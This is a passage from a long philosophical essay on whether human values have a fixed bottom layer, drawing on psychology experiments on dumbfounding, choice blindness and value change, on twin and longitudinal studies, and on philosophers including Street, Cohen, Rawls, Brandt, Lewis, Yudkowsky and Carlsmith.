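| Those who endorsed a reason | 84 | 9 (11%) |
| Those who endorsed a reason and had written it down | 294 | 52 (18%) |
| The same, but those citing harm also had to apply it consistently | 345 | 69 (20%) |

The boxing test is too strict. Someone can object to siblings risking their relationship and still accept boxers risking a broken nose, since she may think that some harms matter more than others or that sport makes certain risks worthwhile. People also often have reasons they don't write down in an online survey. But even under Royzman's rule, which excludes the most people, 9 of the remaining 84 called the siblings' actions wrong and said they couldn't think of a reason why. McHugh's group didn't interview these nine, and an interview might have led some to change their answers, as it did in Royzman's study. McHugh's group replies that pointing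 out people's inconsistencies puts pressure on them too. The rate of dumbfounding is probably above zero but well below the 68% the first study suggested.

Few people changed their judgments in these studies. In the sample of 502 people, 379 called the siblings' behaviour wrong at the beginning and 357 at the end. Only five moved all the way from "wrong" to "right".

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, extended the work beyond Western countries. Half of 42 Chinese students and 49% of 181 Indian participants were dumbfounded by at least one of four stories. More of the Indian participants were dumbfounded by a story about pushing someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five people (26%) than by the story about the siblings (18%), so taboo subjects can't fully explain dumbfounding.

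A third sample, mostly from the Middle East and North Africa, read about a man who promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week and then doesn't. Of 253 participants, 75 called this wrong at first, but only 47 did after reading the counterarguments. The same method hardly changed people's judgments about cannibalism.

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues suggest that people learn to classify acts as wrong through repetition, often without discussing why. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. Someone who grows up where people treat the subject this way gets plenty of practice in condemning incest but very little in explaining what is wrong with it.

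If this is right, a dumbfounded person may only be following an old rule about families, much as a man might follow a rule of always getting to the airport three hours early. The person hasn't necessarily reached a final value.

### Defending the opposite answer

A morally dumbfounded person keeps her judgment even though she can't give reasons for it. In 2012 the Swedish researchers Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg showed that many people can also give reasons for a judgment they never made.

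Researchers asked 160 volunteers to mark how far they agreed with statements on a paper survey attached to a clipboard. Some volunteers read general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. Others read about current issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. On the first page, the researchers had lightly stuck a slip of paper with some of the statements over reversed versions of them. When a volunteer folded that page behind the clipboard, a patch of glue pulled the slip off. If the volunteer had agreed that the surveillance should be forbidden, the mark now sat beside a statement that it should be permitted.

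The researchers then asked the volunteers to read out and explain some of their answers, including two that the researchers had reversed. Sixty-nine percent of the volunteers missed at least one of the two changes. About half argued clearly for the opposite of their original answer on at least one statement. Psychologists call this failure to notice a switched choice "choice blindness".

If people can fluently explain a view they didn't hold five minutes ago, they may also improvise some of their explanations of views they do hold. Asking people why they value things may therefore be an unreliable way to discover the order of their reasons. Hume's questioner uses this method when he relies on the man's answers about exercise and health.

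But the altered answers were mostly on questions where one person's values can support either side. A man who cares about both privacy and safety has an argument against surveillance and an argument for it. When the altered survey shows him favoring surveillance, he may assume that he was thinking of safety. His opinion has changed, at least for now, but he may be defending it with values he already held. The trick would probably fail on a question where his values support only one side, such as whether he approves of torturing his children.

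In a later study, published in 2018, Strandberg and other colleagues tested whether the new opinions last. They reversed some of the answers 140 people had given about political issues, and the participants corrected only about half of the changes. The researchers asked about the same issues again later in the session and once more after a week. Participants' opinions had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still present a week later. It was considerably larger among people the researchers had asked to give arguments for the altered answers, and a second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

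So giving reasons can change a person's opinion as well as report it. This bears on the order of revision, because people changed their opinions without learning anything new about the issue. But these were political opinions, measured over a single week. It would take much longer to find out whether someone who had argued himself into supporting surveillance had come to care less about privacy in general.

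### Showing people a conflict in their own rankings

The American psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to change people's values. His survey, developed in the 1960s, asks people to rank 18 "terminal values", including freedom, equality, wisdom, a comfortable life and national security. They separately rank 18 "instrumental values", which are ways of behaving, such as being honest, ambitious or polite.

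Rokeach called a desirable state of life or of the world a terminal value, and a desirable way of behaving an instrumental value. These labels don't show which values a person holds for their own sake. A man who ranks national security first may want it only to keep his family safe, which makes it an instrumental value in the sense used here. Someone who keeps a promise to a dead friend may value honesty as an end, although Rokeach listed it as instrumental. His results therefore show how people rank things they care about, but not why they care about them.

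In the late 1960s Rokeach had students at Michigan State University rank the terminal values. He then showed some of them how earlier students there had ranked the same list, with freedom first and equality eleventh. He suggested that students seemed to care much more about their own freedom than about other people's, and invited them to consider their own rankings in that light. He also showed them that people who supported civil rights demonstrations tended to rank equality higher. The session took less than an hour. A control group ranked the values without seeing any of this.

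The students who had seen the comparison ranked equality higher afterwards, and the difference from the control group was still there more than a year later. Some months after the session, both groups received a letter inviting them to join the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, for a dollar. More than twice as many students responded from the experimental group as from the control group.

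A sceptic could say that Rokeach had made it obvious which answer he approved of. That would explain an immediate change, and perhaps some of the later ones, since students who recognised the survey might remember what he wanted. It explains the response to the letter much less well, because nothing in the letter connected it with him. Rokeach thought students were unhappy to find themselves less fair than they had supposed, and changed to think well of themselves again. He found that those who said they were dissatisfied with what they had learned about themselves changed the most.

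The ranking may exaggerate the changes. The ranks from 1 to 18 always add up to 171, so a student who moves equality up three places has to move other values down by a total of three places. She might have to rank a comfortable life lower even if she cares about it as much as before.

In 1979 Rokeach and his colleagues used the method in a half-hour television programme, *The Great American Values Test*, which several stations broadcast at the same time in one part of Washington State but not in a similar city elsewhere in the state. Viewers who watched without interruption changed their rankings in the intended direction and later gave more money to related causes. But people chose whether to watch, and those who watched the whole programme may have been unusually open to its message.

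Greg Maio and colleagues used a similar confrontation in an experiment published in 2009. When participants came to care more about one group of values, they also cared more about compatible values and less about conflicting ones. Unrelated values stayed about the same. A forced ranking wouldn't explain why the conflicting values were the ones that fell, only why some values did.

This is some of the better evidence for the coherence view. The students learned no new fact about what equality leads to, so they weren't changing the means to a fixed end. A defender of the layered view could reply that they had always wanted to be fair, or to think of themselves as fair, and discovered that their rankings didn't serve this. That is possible, but then the layer that stayed fixed wasn't among the values they had ranked, and nobody has tested whether a similar confrontation could change it too.

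### The same questions years later

Experiments show what can change people's values. Researchers learn what usually happens to those values by asking the same people the same questions over many years.

People's answers often change between interviews, but this may not mean much. A woman might answer a question about divorce differently because she has just been to a wedding, or because she misread it. In a study published in 2020, the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey worked out how to distinguish such wobbles from lasting change when people have answered a question three times. If people really update their views, a person's second answer should predict her third much better than her first answer does. If each person instead has a settled level and her answers vary around it, the first answer should be as good a guide as the second. Roughly,

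predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α and β adjust for the general pattern of answers, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. Suppose α is 0 and β is 1, and the woman answers 4 on a five-point scale and then 2. If φ is 1, her view has moved and the prediction is 2. If φ is ½, the two answers are equally informative and the prediction is 3, halfway between them.

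Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Results varied by question, but overall they fitted settled levels better than updating, and most changes didn't last. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on high-profile issues and public behaviour.

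This bears only on the order in which people revise their views. A person may settle on a view about divorce because of her religion, because of what she thinks divorce does to children, or because her friends all agree, and her answers would look the same whatever the reason. The method is also poor at detecting slow change. If a man's position moves by a tenth of a point every two years while his answers fluctuate by a whole point, four years of interviews will probably suggest that his position hasn't changed. After forty years it will have moved by two points. In a 2023 study using longer surveys from several countries, Philipp Lersch found more potential for adults to keep changing over their lives.

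Most questions in the General Social Survey ask about opinions and habits, which may change more easily than values do. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz and his colleagues have measured broader values. Schwartz proposed ten that people in many different societies recognise, including security, achievement, benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare and for nature). He called them basic because they are so general, which is not how Sen uses the word.

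These values are fairly stable in adulthood. In a 2016 study, Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that those who cared more than others about a given value at the start usually still did at the end. This measure of stability compares people with one another, so it can miss a change that everyone shares. If a group of friends all care much less about excitement at sixty than they did at thirty, but their order from most to least adventurous is the same, the measure will show perfect stability.

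A large upheaval tests stability more severely than three ordinary years. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues surveyed people of Finnish descent before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. After the move, the migrants cared more about universalism and security and less about power and achievement. By a later survey, these values had moved back towards their pre-migration levels.

The return looks consistent with Kiley and Vaisey's settled level. A defender of the layered view may take it as a sign of something fixed underneath, but the migrants' answers could also have returned to the old level because daily life had become ordinary again. A family that has just arrived in a new country has good reason to worry about security, and less reason once it has a flat and steady work.

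When these values do change, a person who comes to care more about one usually comes to care less about those that conflict with it. Anat Bardi and colleagues found this pattern, also seen in Maio's experiment, across several studies published in 2009. They also found that values changed more in people who had been through more life-changing events.

### What twins can show

Twin studies bear on the order of causes. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more closely in how much they care about tradition, say, researchers usually attribute the extra resemblance to genes. The simplest estimate of the share of the differences between people that genes account for is

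h² = 2 × (r for identical twins − r for fraternal twins)

where r is the correlation between twins. Suppose that r is 0.40 for identical twins and 0.22 for fraternal ones. Then h² is 0.36, so genes account for 36% of the differences. The calculation leaves 4% for the home that the twins shared. The other 60% covers everything that made twins differ, including separate friends, separate jobs and careless answers to the survey. (All this assumes that families and neighbours don't treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect their values.)

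In 2008, Julie Schermer and colleagues published a study of Schwartz's values in adult Australian twins. Genes accounted for roughly a tenth to two-fifths of the differences between people, depending on the value, and experiences the twins didn't share accounted for most of the rest.

These figures concern differences between people, so they don't establish that people inherit part of a bottom layer. If everybody cared equally about avoiding pain because of genes that everybody shares, a twin study would find no genetic influence, because there would be no differences to explain. Twin studies are therefore least able to detect genetic influence on the values that Frankfurt thought every human being shares.

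A genetically influenced value can still have a source in experience. A boy who is restless from birth may try more new things, enjoy many of them and come to care about novelty. His identical twin, equally restless, will probably do the same, and their resemblance will count as genetic in the calculation. Yet each may have learned to love novelty much as Allport's sailor learned to love the sea.

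### Stable answers and hidden reasons

A woman who puts honesty near the top of Rokeach's list at twenty-five and again at sixty-five has kept that value for forty years. But she may never have had a job in which lying would have helped her. If she had, she might have reasoned her way out of honesty like the man who did, or found that she couldn't lie however much honesty hurt her. We can't tell from her two rankings which she would have done, or whether she valued honesty for its own sake or because it made people trust her.

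Changeable answers are just as hard to interpret. The volunteer who defended surveillance because of a mark he hadn't made may still care as much as before about his children, privacy and safety. To find out whether such values are fixed, researchers would need to follow people through events that gave them strong reasons to abandon those values, and ask each time what they believed and why. They would also have to check some of the explanations, because people can easily explain answers that aren't theirs.

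## Whether a value's origin counts against it

People who learn what caused them to have a value sometimes mistake that cause for the value's purpose. A mother reads that natural selection favoured parents who looked after their children, since those parents left more descendants, and wonders whether she loves her daughter in order to spread her genes. She has learned what caused parental love, but her question is about her reasons, and for nearly every parent the answer is no.

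### What parental love is for

Suppose a hospital tells a mother that it swapped two babies six years ago, and that the girl she has raised is not related to her. If she had loved the girl only as a way of spreading her genes, she should now lose interest and ask for the other child. Most mothers would dread having to give up the girl they know. Similarly, a father whose aim was to spread his genes would be keen to donate sperm, which could give him dozens of children at no expense, but few fathers ever look into it.

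The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Terminal Value* makes the same distinction. It describes genetic fitness as an implicit goal of evolution but not a goal of humans. It adds that values such as friendship and curiosity were once instrumental to fitness and have become terminal. This misleadingly makes the change sound like that of Allport's sailor, who went to sea for his wages and came to love it. The mother's ancestors didn't look after their children for the sake of their genes and only later grow fond of them. Their love was a means only in the sense that it promoted genetic fitness.

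In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street likens valuing to the mechanism that snaps a Venus flytrap shut on an insect. Each links a circumstance to a response that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce. The flytrap's mechanism has the function of catching insects, though the plant has no desire to catch them. Parental love may likewise have the function of keeping children alive until they have children themselves, and may have had it long before anyone knew about genes.

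The evolutionary function of parental love therefore helps explain why it exists, but isn't a reason parents have for loving their children. If every cause of a value were a deeper value, we couldn't stop at reproduction. Parental love helped our ancestors reproduce partly because human babies are helpless, and that helplessness has causes too. If we kept tracing causes back, we would eventually have to count the formation of the Earth as a deeper value, even though nobody loves their child for the sake of that.

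Street points out that natural selection explains patterns in a population, such as why most parents care about their children, but not why one particular person has the attitude she has. To explain why a particular mother loves her daughter, we would have to mention their history together, such as six years of putting her to bed.

### Street's dilemma for realists

A value's origin might still give people a reason to doubt that they value the right things. Street raises this doubt in an argument against realism about value, the theory that some things are good or bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes. A realist thinks Hitler was depraved whatever anybody thinks of him, now or after any amount of reflection.

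Street's premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. People in very different societies think they should return favours and owe more to their children than to strangers. They could in principle have thought the opposite, but creatures that saw kinship as a reason to attack someone would have left few descendants. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel obliged to kill other men's infants, and women might not hold it against them. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and that not every trait is an adaptation. She also thinks selection worked indirectly, by shaping unreflective tendencies that people can notice and reject.

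The realist has to say how this influence relates to the independent truths about value. One option is to say they are unrelated. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide where the boat goes. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. Likewise, our evaluative judgments could match the truths only by luck, so most of them are probably wrong. A realist could answer that people have since corrected their values by reflecting on them. Street replies that people can judge some of their values only by relying on other values. If selection distorted their values in general, it also distorted the ones they use for checking.

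The other option is to say that selection favoured people who could recognise the truth about value. Derek Parfit suggested that humans might owe their success to their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs owe theirs to speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a better one is that certain judgments helped our ancestors simply because of the behaviour they led to. Parents who thought they should care for their children did so, and more of those children survived.

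The rival account is simpler, because it doesn't need independent truths about value. It is also clearer. An animal that doesn't notice a fire may burn to death, but it is hard to see what would happen to one that didn't notice an independent truth about value. The rival account can also explain tendencies that many people now reject, such as favouring members of one's own group, whereas a realist can hardly say that our ancestors did this because they saw that it was right.

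Realists have defended both options. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular normative claim is true and the other if it is false. Such a strategy might use the claim that pain is bad. If pain is bad, then selection led people to the truth by making them hate injuries, although it would have made them hate injuries even if pain weren't bad. If pain isn't bad, nearly everyone is wrong about it, and a realist shouldn't mind a theory that implies this.

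Street could object that this reply relies on a judgment about pain to show that such judgments are sound. That is true, but it is hard to see how anyone could check their values without relying on some of them, as she says herself.

Other realists identify facts about value with ordinary natural facts, which our ancestors could have learned to notice as they noticed fires and cliffs. Street asks what determines which natural facts are facts about value. On Peter Railton's theory, roughly, what is good for a woman is whatever she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. If her attitudes changed enough, a long life might stop being good for her, so Street counts this theory as antirealist. If the answer to her question doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, Street thinks the dilemma returns, because realists must then explain how selection could have led people to the right answer.

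### The badness of pain

Realists often give pain as their best example of something that is bad whatever anyone thinks, and the runner's chain of reasons also ended with pain. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation in the leg. He still has reasons to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk, but it would be odd to insist that the sensation itself gives him a reason to get rid of it. If "pain" just means a certain sensation, it doesn't seem to be bad independently of our attitudes. If it means a sensation that the person is unreflectively inclined to avoid, its badness depends partly on that inclination.

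The realists Parfit and Thomas Nagel held that the badness of pain doesn't depend on people's beliefs about whether it is bad, but they can accept that it depends on how much the sufferer dislikes it. So the example of pain doesn't refute realism as they define it.

Street concludes that "valuing was (and still is) prior to value". On her account, nothing was valuable before there was life, and then creatures that valued certain things tended to survive. People can still be mistaken about value on this account. In one version, which she uses as an illustration, a man has a reason to do something if he would still judge that he had one after testing all his evaluative judgments against one another. If he thinks outsiders deserve less than his own group, and that judgment wouldn't survive the test, he is wrong by his own standards.

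This is close to the coherence view, and Street says that people who reflect treat some judgments as fixed "if only for the time being". But the runner's dislike of pain might survive every round of testing, so a defender of the layered view could accept all of Street's argument. The argument is about what makes pain bad, and the runner would still avoid pain for its own sake whether or not Street is right about that.

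### Growing up in another family

Street thinks that any sufficiently large influence on our values would raise the same problem for realists. Most people know more about their upbringing than about their ancestors' reproductive success, and its influence can trouble even people who have no opinion about realism. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in a communist family in Montreal and was still a firm egalitarian many years later. In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Cohen asks how he could go on holding views that he knew his upbringing had given him.

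He imagines identical twins who grow up apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet at twenty, each has already heard the other's arguments and knows how to answer them. Then each realises that if they had grown up in each other's homes, she would almost certainly have her sister's beliefs. Cohen thinks that this ought to shake them, and that the rest of us should be just as troubled by a twin we can only imagine. His argument, slightly shortened, is:

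- It isn't rational to believe one thing rather than a rival when you know that you have no good reason to prefer it.
- You have no good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
- Many people can see that their upbringing, and not better grounds, explains why they believe one rather than the other.
- So these people's beliefs are irrational.

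Someone who grew up believing that the Earth is round needn't worry that his belief came from his upbringing, because he can point to better evidence than a flat-earther has. Neither twin can point to better evidence than the other. Both may have thought hard and have respectable grounds for their views, but only their upbringing explains why they disagree.

Cohen uses his own training to argue that even careful scholars' beliefs can depend on where they studied. In 1961 he could have gone to Harvard or Oxford, and he chose Oxford because moving to Europe sounded more exciting. There he learned to separate statements true by definition from those true because of how the world is. The Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine denied that anyone could draw this distinction. Cohen worked through Quine's arguments and decided they failed. But he noticed that most people of his generation who had studied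 at Harvard agreed with Quine, and he couldn't believe this was an accident.

Cohen wasn't sure that his argument was sound. It puzzled him that people can follow it and still feel no need to give up their beliefs. Boot calls the argument fallacious in an essay also titled *Paradoxes of Conviction*.

The argument needs two beliefs that can't both be true, so it applies to only some values. If one twin loves singing because her adoptive parents sang, and the other loves chess because hers played it, neither has to think the other is mistaken. Cohen's egalitarianism is more vulnerable to the argument, since a twin with moderate politics would say some of the inequality he condemned was acceptable.

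The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that it is hard to find a principle that would undermine beliefs like the twins' without undermining nearly everything else we believe. Srinivasan develops this objection in *The Archimedean Urge* (2015). She believes that Paris is the capital of France only because somebody taught her so, which is no reason to doubt it. A sceptic might say that people know something only if they wouldn't have believed it had it been false, and that the twins' beliefs fail this test. But everybody's belief that they aren't a brain in a vat fails it too, since a brain in a vat would believe the same. Anyone who applied the test consistently would have to give up far more than their religious and political beliefs.

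Srinivasan adds that sceptics' own principles depend on their backgrounds. She suspects that philosophers' opinions about one such principle depend heavily on whether they studied at Oxford in the early twenty-first century. A sceptic who relies on it trusts the sort of judgment he tells other people to distrust. She doesn't think this solves the problem, because people who share the sceptic's principles may find that their own standards count against their beliefs.

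In one of Srinivasan's examples, you have known Robert for years and trust his judgment as much as your own. Then you find out that he thinks homosexuality is immoral, and no argument changes his mind. Srinivasan thinks you should probably conclude that something has impaired his judgment on this subject, perhaps growing up in a bigoted home. Your only reason for thinking so is that homosexuality isn't immoral, which is the point you and he disagree about.

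That seems the right thing to conclude about Robert, but he could say the same about you. Srinivasan describes, without endorsing, a view on which some people are simply lucky in their upbringing and know things that others can't. She thinks many people dislike this view because it seems unfair, and that arguments like Cohen's get some of their appeal from this sense of unfairness. In her later paper *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), she again doubts that revealing a belief's contingent origin is a promising way to undermine its justification.

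So a conviction's origin counts against it only when combined with a further claim, for example that homes like Robert's tend to give people false beliefs about sex. The twins have no such claim about each other's homes that both would accept.

### Three women who want to stay on the farm

Some origins seem to make a value suspect, even when the value doesn't contradict anything other people believe. Suppose three thirty-year-old women live on farms and say they don't want to study.

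Anna's parents loved their farm and taught her to love it too. Her brother went to university, and she could have gone.

Bina wanted to be a doctor when she was ten, but the nearest school took only boys after the age of eleven. By fourteen she was saying that studying was for people with nothing better to do. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about changes like this, and takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen worried about what such changes do to measures of well-being. He cited a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine, in which nearly half the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. The widows were probably no healthier than the widowers, but had learned to expect less.

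Carla was about to leave for university, but her brother needed help with the harvest and hired a skilled hypnotist. The next morning she woke up wanting to stay. The philosopher Alfred Mele described a similar case in the 1990s, in which a dean has brainwashers give an easy-going professor the values of her most industrious colleague.

All three women may love farming for its own sake. Bina's change of heart probably spared her years of frustration, but she doesn't love the farm in order to avoid frustration, any more than the mother loves her daughter in order to spread her genes. Carla's love of the farm serves her brother's purpose, which isn't one of her own. Anna's love has causes too. If Bina's and Carla's wishes are suspect and Anna's isn't, it must be because they have different kinds of causes.

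A failure to respond to reasons doesn't seem enough to explain what might be wrong with Bina's and Carla's values. The fox's mistake gives the explanation some support, because being out of reach is a reason not to jump for the grapes but no reason to think them sour. But a skilful hypnotist could leave Carla as open to argument as she ever was, so that she would give up farming if it ruined her health. Plenty of ordinary values also don't respond to arguments. The mother wouldn't love her daughter less if someone proved that the girl next door was cleverer and kinder.

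Mele answers that the brainwashers bypass the professor's capacity to control her own mental life. The hypnotist did that to Carla, who had no chance to consider the change and reject it. But Anna's parents began when she was two, and she couldn't consider anything then. A defender of Mele can say that a toddler has no such capacity to bypass, while Carla was an adult with plans that the hypnotist overrode. This explains much of why we think he wronged her. Mele's account fits Bina less well. She didn't notice her change of heart, which for Elster distinguishes sour grapes from the Stoic's deliberate effort to want only what he can have. But people come to like most things without deciding to, as happened to the girl who fell in love with climbing in an afternoon.

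In the early 1990s John Christman proposed asking whether the person would have resisted the change if she had attended to how it was happening. A related test is to tell her now how it happened and see whether she still accepts the value. Anna would still accept hers, since she has always known that she takes after her parents. Carla might be furious and reject hers. But if the hypnotist also made her glad of the change, her approval would be another product of the hypnosis. It would count for as little as reflection does in Street's argument if selection has distorted all the values that people reflect with.

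If the hypnotist left some of Carla's values alone, she can use those to judge what he did. She may, for example, hate being tricked as much as she did before. Nobody can judge all their values this way at once, because every value they might use was shaped at least partly by their ancestors or their early upbringing. People can therefore criticise some of their values for their origins only while they trust other values.

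In both Bina's and Carla's cases, the process would have produced much the same result however badly the life suited them. The hypnotist would have made Carla want to stay even if farm work had bored her, and Bina would probably have come to accept whatever the village allowed. Anna, by contrast, knew farming well and had seen her brother leave, and she would probably have left too if she had hated early mornings. The difference is one of degree, since many parents would do their best to make a bored child stay, and some children who never had a choice happen to get a life that suits them.

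An origin like Bina's is therefore a reason to look at the value again. Suppose a college for adults opens nearby, and she goes for a term. She may find that she still wants to be a doctor, in which case she lost a great deal when the school turned her away. Or she may like the classes well enough and be happy to get back to the farm. If so, she loves the farm for its own sake, as she did before she went. She doesn't have to replace that love because of how it began, though the school still wronged her by turning her away.

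## What each answer implies for reflection and for changing one's values

A term at the college might show Bina that she had wanted to be a doctor all along, or the classes might create that wish. The layered, coherence and process views disagree about which usually happens when people reflect.

On the layered view, Bina's final values exist before she reflects, and she finds out what they are by reflecting, though she can get them wrong. On the coherence view, she starts with many values, some of which conflict, and reflection changes them until they fit together. On the process view, reflection is one more experience that shapes her, so it partly produces the values she reports at the end.

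Imagine two copies of Bina. One spends a term at the college and then a summer on the farm, and the other does the same in the opposite order. Both end up with the same information and no factual mistakes, but one wants to study medicine and the other wants to farm. On the layered view, at least one of them is wrong about what she values, or something other than reflection has changed her values. A coherence theorist can say that both have reflected well and arranged the same values differently. On the process view, this divergence is roughly what we would expect.

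### Adjusting principles and judgments

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives the best-known account of reflection as adjustment. A person starts with her considered judgments, the ones she makes confidently, when she is calm and has nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she gives up whichever she finds less convincing, and continues until nothing conflicts. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

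Suppose a woman thinks that people should keep whatever they earn, but also that the town should buy her neighbour a wheelchair, which would require taxing somebody. She might decide that the neighbour has no claim on the town. Or she might keep her judgment about the wheelchair and conclude that people should keep what they earn only once everyone can get out of the house. Rawls also wanted people to consider rival principles and the arguments for them, including some they had never thought of. He later called this wide reflective equilibrium, and used "narrow" for only making one's existing opinions consistent.

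Richard Brandt, a philosopher writing in the same decade, thought this trusted people's convictions too much. He asked why a coherent set of fictions should be better than an incoherent one, if the judgments a person starts with are no better than fictions. A bigot with consistent views can also reach equilibrium. Rawls's defenders can answer that confident, calm judgments deserve some trust at the start, but they are then conceding what the coherence theorist conceded about the two witnesses, whose agreement counts as evidence only if neither was guessing.

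### What a better-informed self would want

Brandt wanted a test that relied on facts instead of convictions. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy" or arise from it. In this process, a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant information at the times when it could make a difference, without anyone praising her, scolding her or telling her what to want.

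A man who grew up hungry might now fill his garage with tinned food. Each time he reaches for another tin, he reminds himself that he has savings and the shop is open every day. Brandt's test counts his urge as irrational if these reminders make it fade, but as rational if he learned it so thoroughly that no amount of reminding weakens it. Brandt accepted this consequence, but it makes the test a poor guide to what the man values. The heavily trained rats also kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted, despite what they knew.

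Vivid information can also remove a desire without showing anything wrong with it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that someone who vividly pictured what was happening in everybody's intestines might lose all desire to eat with friends, though most of us would say he should stop picturing it.

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis argued instead that something is a value, roughly, if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing to be wanting to want something, so an addict who wishes he didn't crave a drug does not value the drug. Conditions are ideal when a person has imagined the thing as fully as he can. On this account, the man with the tins can keep his urge forever without valuing tins, provided he would rather be rid of the urge.

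Lewis also had to say who "we" are, since different people might come to value different things under the same conditions. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this lack of convergence a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. One can say that nothing is a value unless everybody would value it under those conditions, which may leave no values at all, or that values differ from person to person. The two copies of Bina raise the same problem within one person. If she would value medicine after one course of reflection and farming after another, Lewis's definition doesn't determine which of them is her value.

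Loeb (1995) points out that accounts of this kind combine the idea that a person's good must have some connection with what moves her and the idea that her motives would be better if she knew all the facts. Both ideas are attractive, but the more she would have to change to know all the facts, the weaker her connection with the resulting motives.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati developed this objection in the mid-1990s. To compare the lives open to her, a woman would need to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel doubted that one mind could hold all this knowledge. Part of what an Amish upbringing is like, in his example, is not knowing what other lives offer, and anyone who has already sampled those lives can't experience that ignorance. If she forgot each life before trying the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she would have verdicts from people with different tastes,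 and no reason to expect them to agree. Sobel added that her fully informed self might regard her actual life as we would regard life after a severe brain injury, and think she would be better off dead.

Rosati asked why the woman should listen to this adviser, since living through thousands of lives would give the adviser a different character and the tastes of a stranger who happened to share the woman's past. If the layered view is true, the woman has a good reason to listen, because the adviser has the same final values and merely knows more. She should trust the adviser as she would trust a doctor who wanted exactly what she wanted. If the layered view is false, the adviser may have acquired her own values while living those other lives.

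### Extrapolating a person's wishes

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is a proposal about what people should build a very powerful artificial intelligence to do. In it, he tried to describe how far one can go in working out what somebody would want. His simplest case is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

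Yudkowsky then applies the idea to harder cases. In one, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever planned the murder. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. His full formula covers what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

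Yudkowsky names three ways a volition can be unclear. It has spread if the person might end up wanting different things, depending on chance or unpredictable details. It has muddle if it is inconsistent, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Its distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is now. He would agree with a nearby volition as soon as he heard the explanation, but would find a distant one incomprehensible.

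He gives our distant selves little authority to make positive demands. If there were an 80% chance that our remote successors would love cheesecake for reasons we couldn't understand, he thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason not to destroy what we have. He also says that in everyday life nobody should act on a guess about a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree.

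Yudkowsky's treatment of spread matters most for the question of a bottom layer. A defender of the layered view would expect spread to shrink as people learned more, because each discovery would bring them closer to values they already had. Although Yudkowsky's proposal uses the language of discovery, he thinks some spread may come from decisions people have not yet made, in which case the right response is to leave the options open until they make them. He also says different starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable endpoints, or all to the same one.

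### When the order of reflection matters

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith set out his doubts about the view that a thing is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. He had leaned towards such accounts himself.

Carlsmith imagines a robot whose makers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a particular slot in its design. Someone could give this robot more knowledge and check that it still wanted paperclips, but they wouldn't need to, because its goal is already written in the slot. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, habits and desires. Idealisation is supposed to turn this tangle into something definite, so nobody can choose the right procedure by checking that it preserves a person's true values, which aren't settled beforehand.

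Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or bad logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. She thinks reading it would brainwash her, though afterward she would think it had opened her eyes. "Full information" would seem to include the novel, but Carlsmith finds nothing in the facts to settle which description is right.

Some invented numbers show how the order of experiences could matter. Let w be the weight the woman gives to strangers' interests, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as her own), and suppose she starts at 0.5. Reading the novel halves w, and a month of volunteering in a hospice moves w halfway from its current value to 1.

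| Order | Start | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, then hospice | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Hospice, then novel | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

She learns the same things either way, but one way leaves her above her starting point and the other leaves her below it. Alternating forever wouldn't help, because she would eventually swing between 1/3 after each reading and 2/3 after each month in the hospice.

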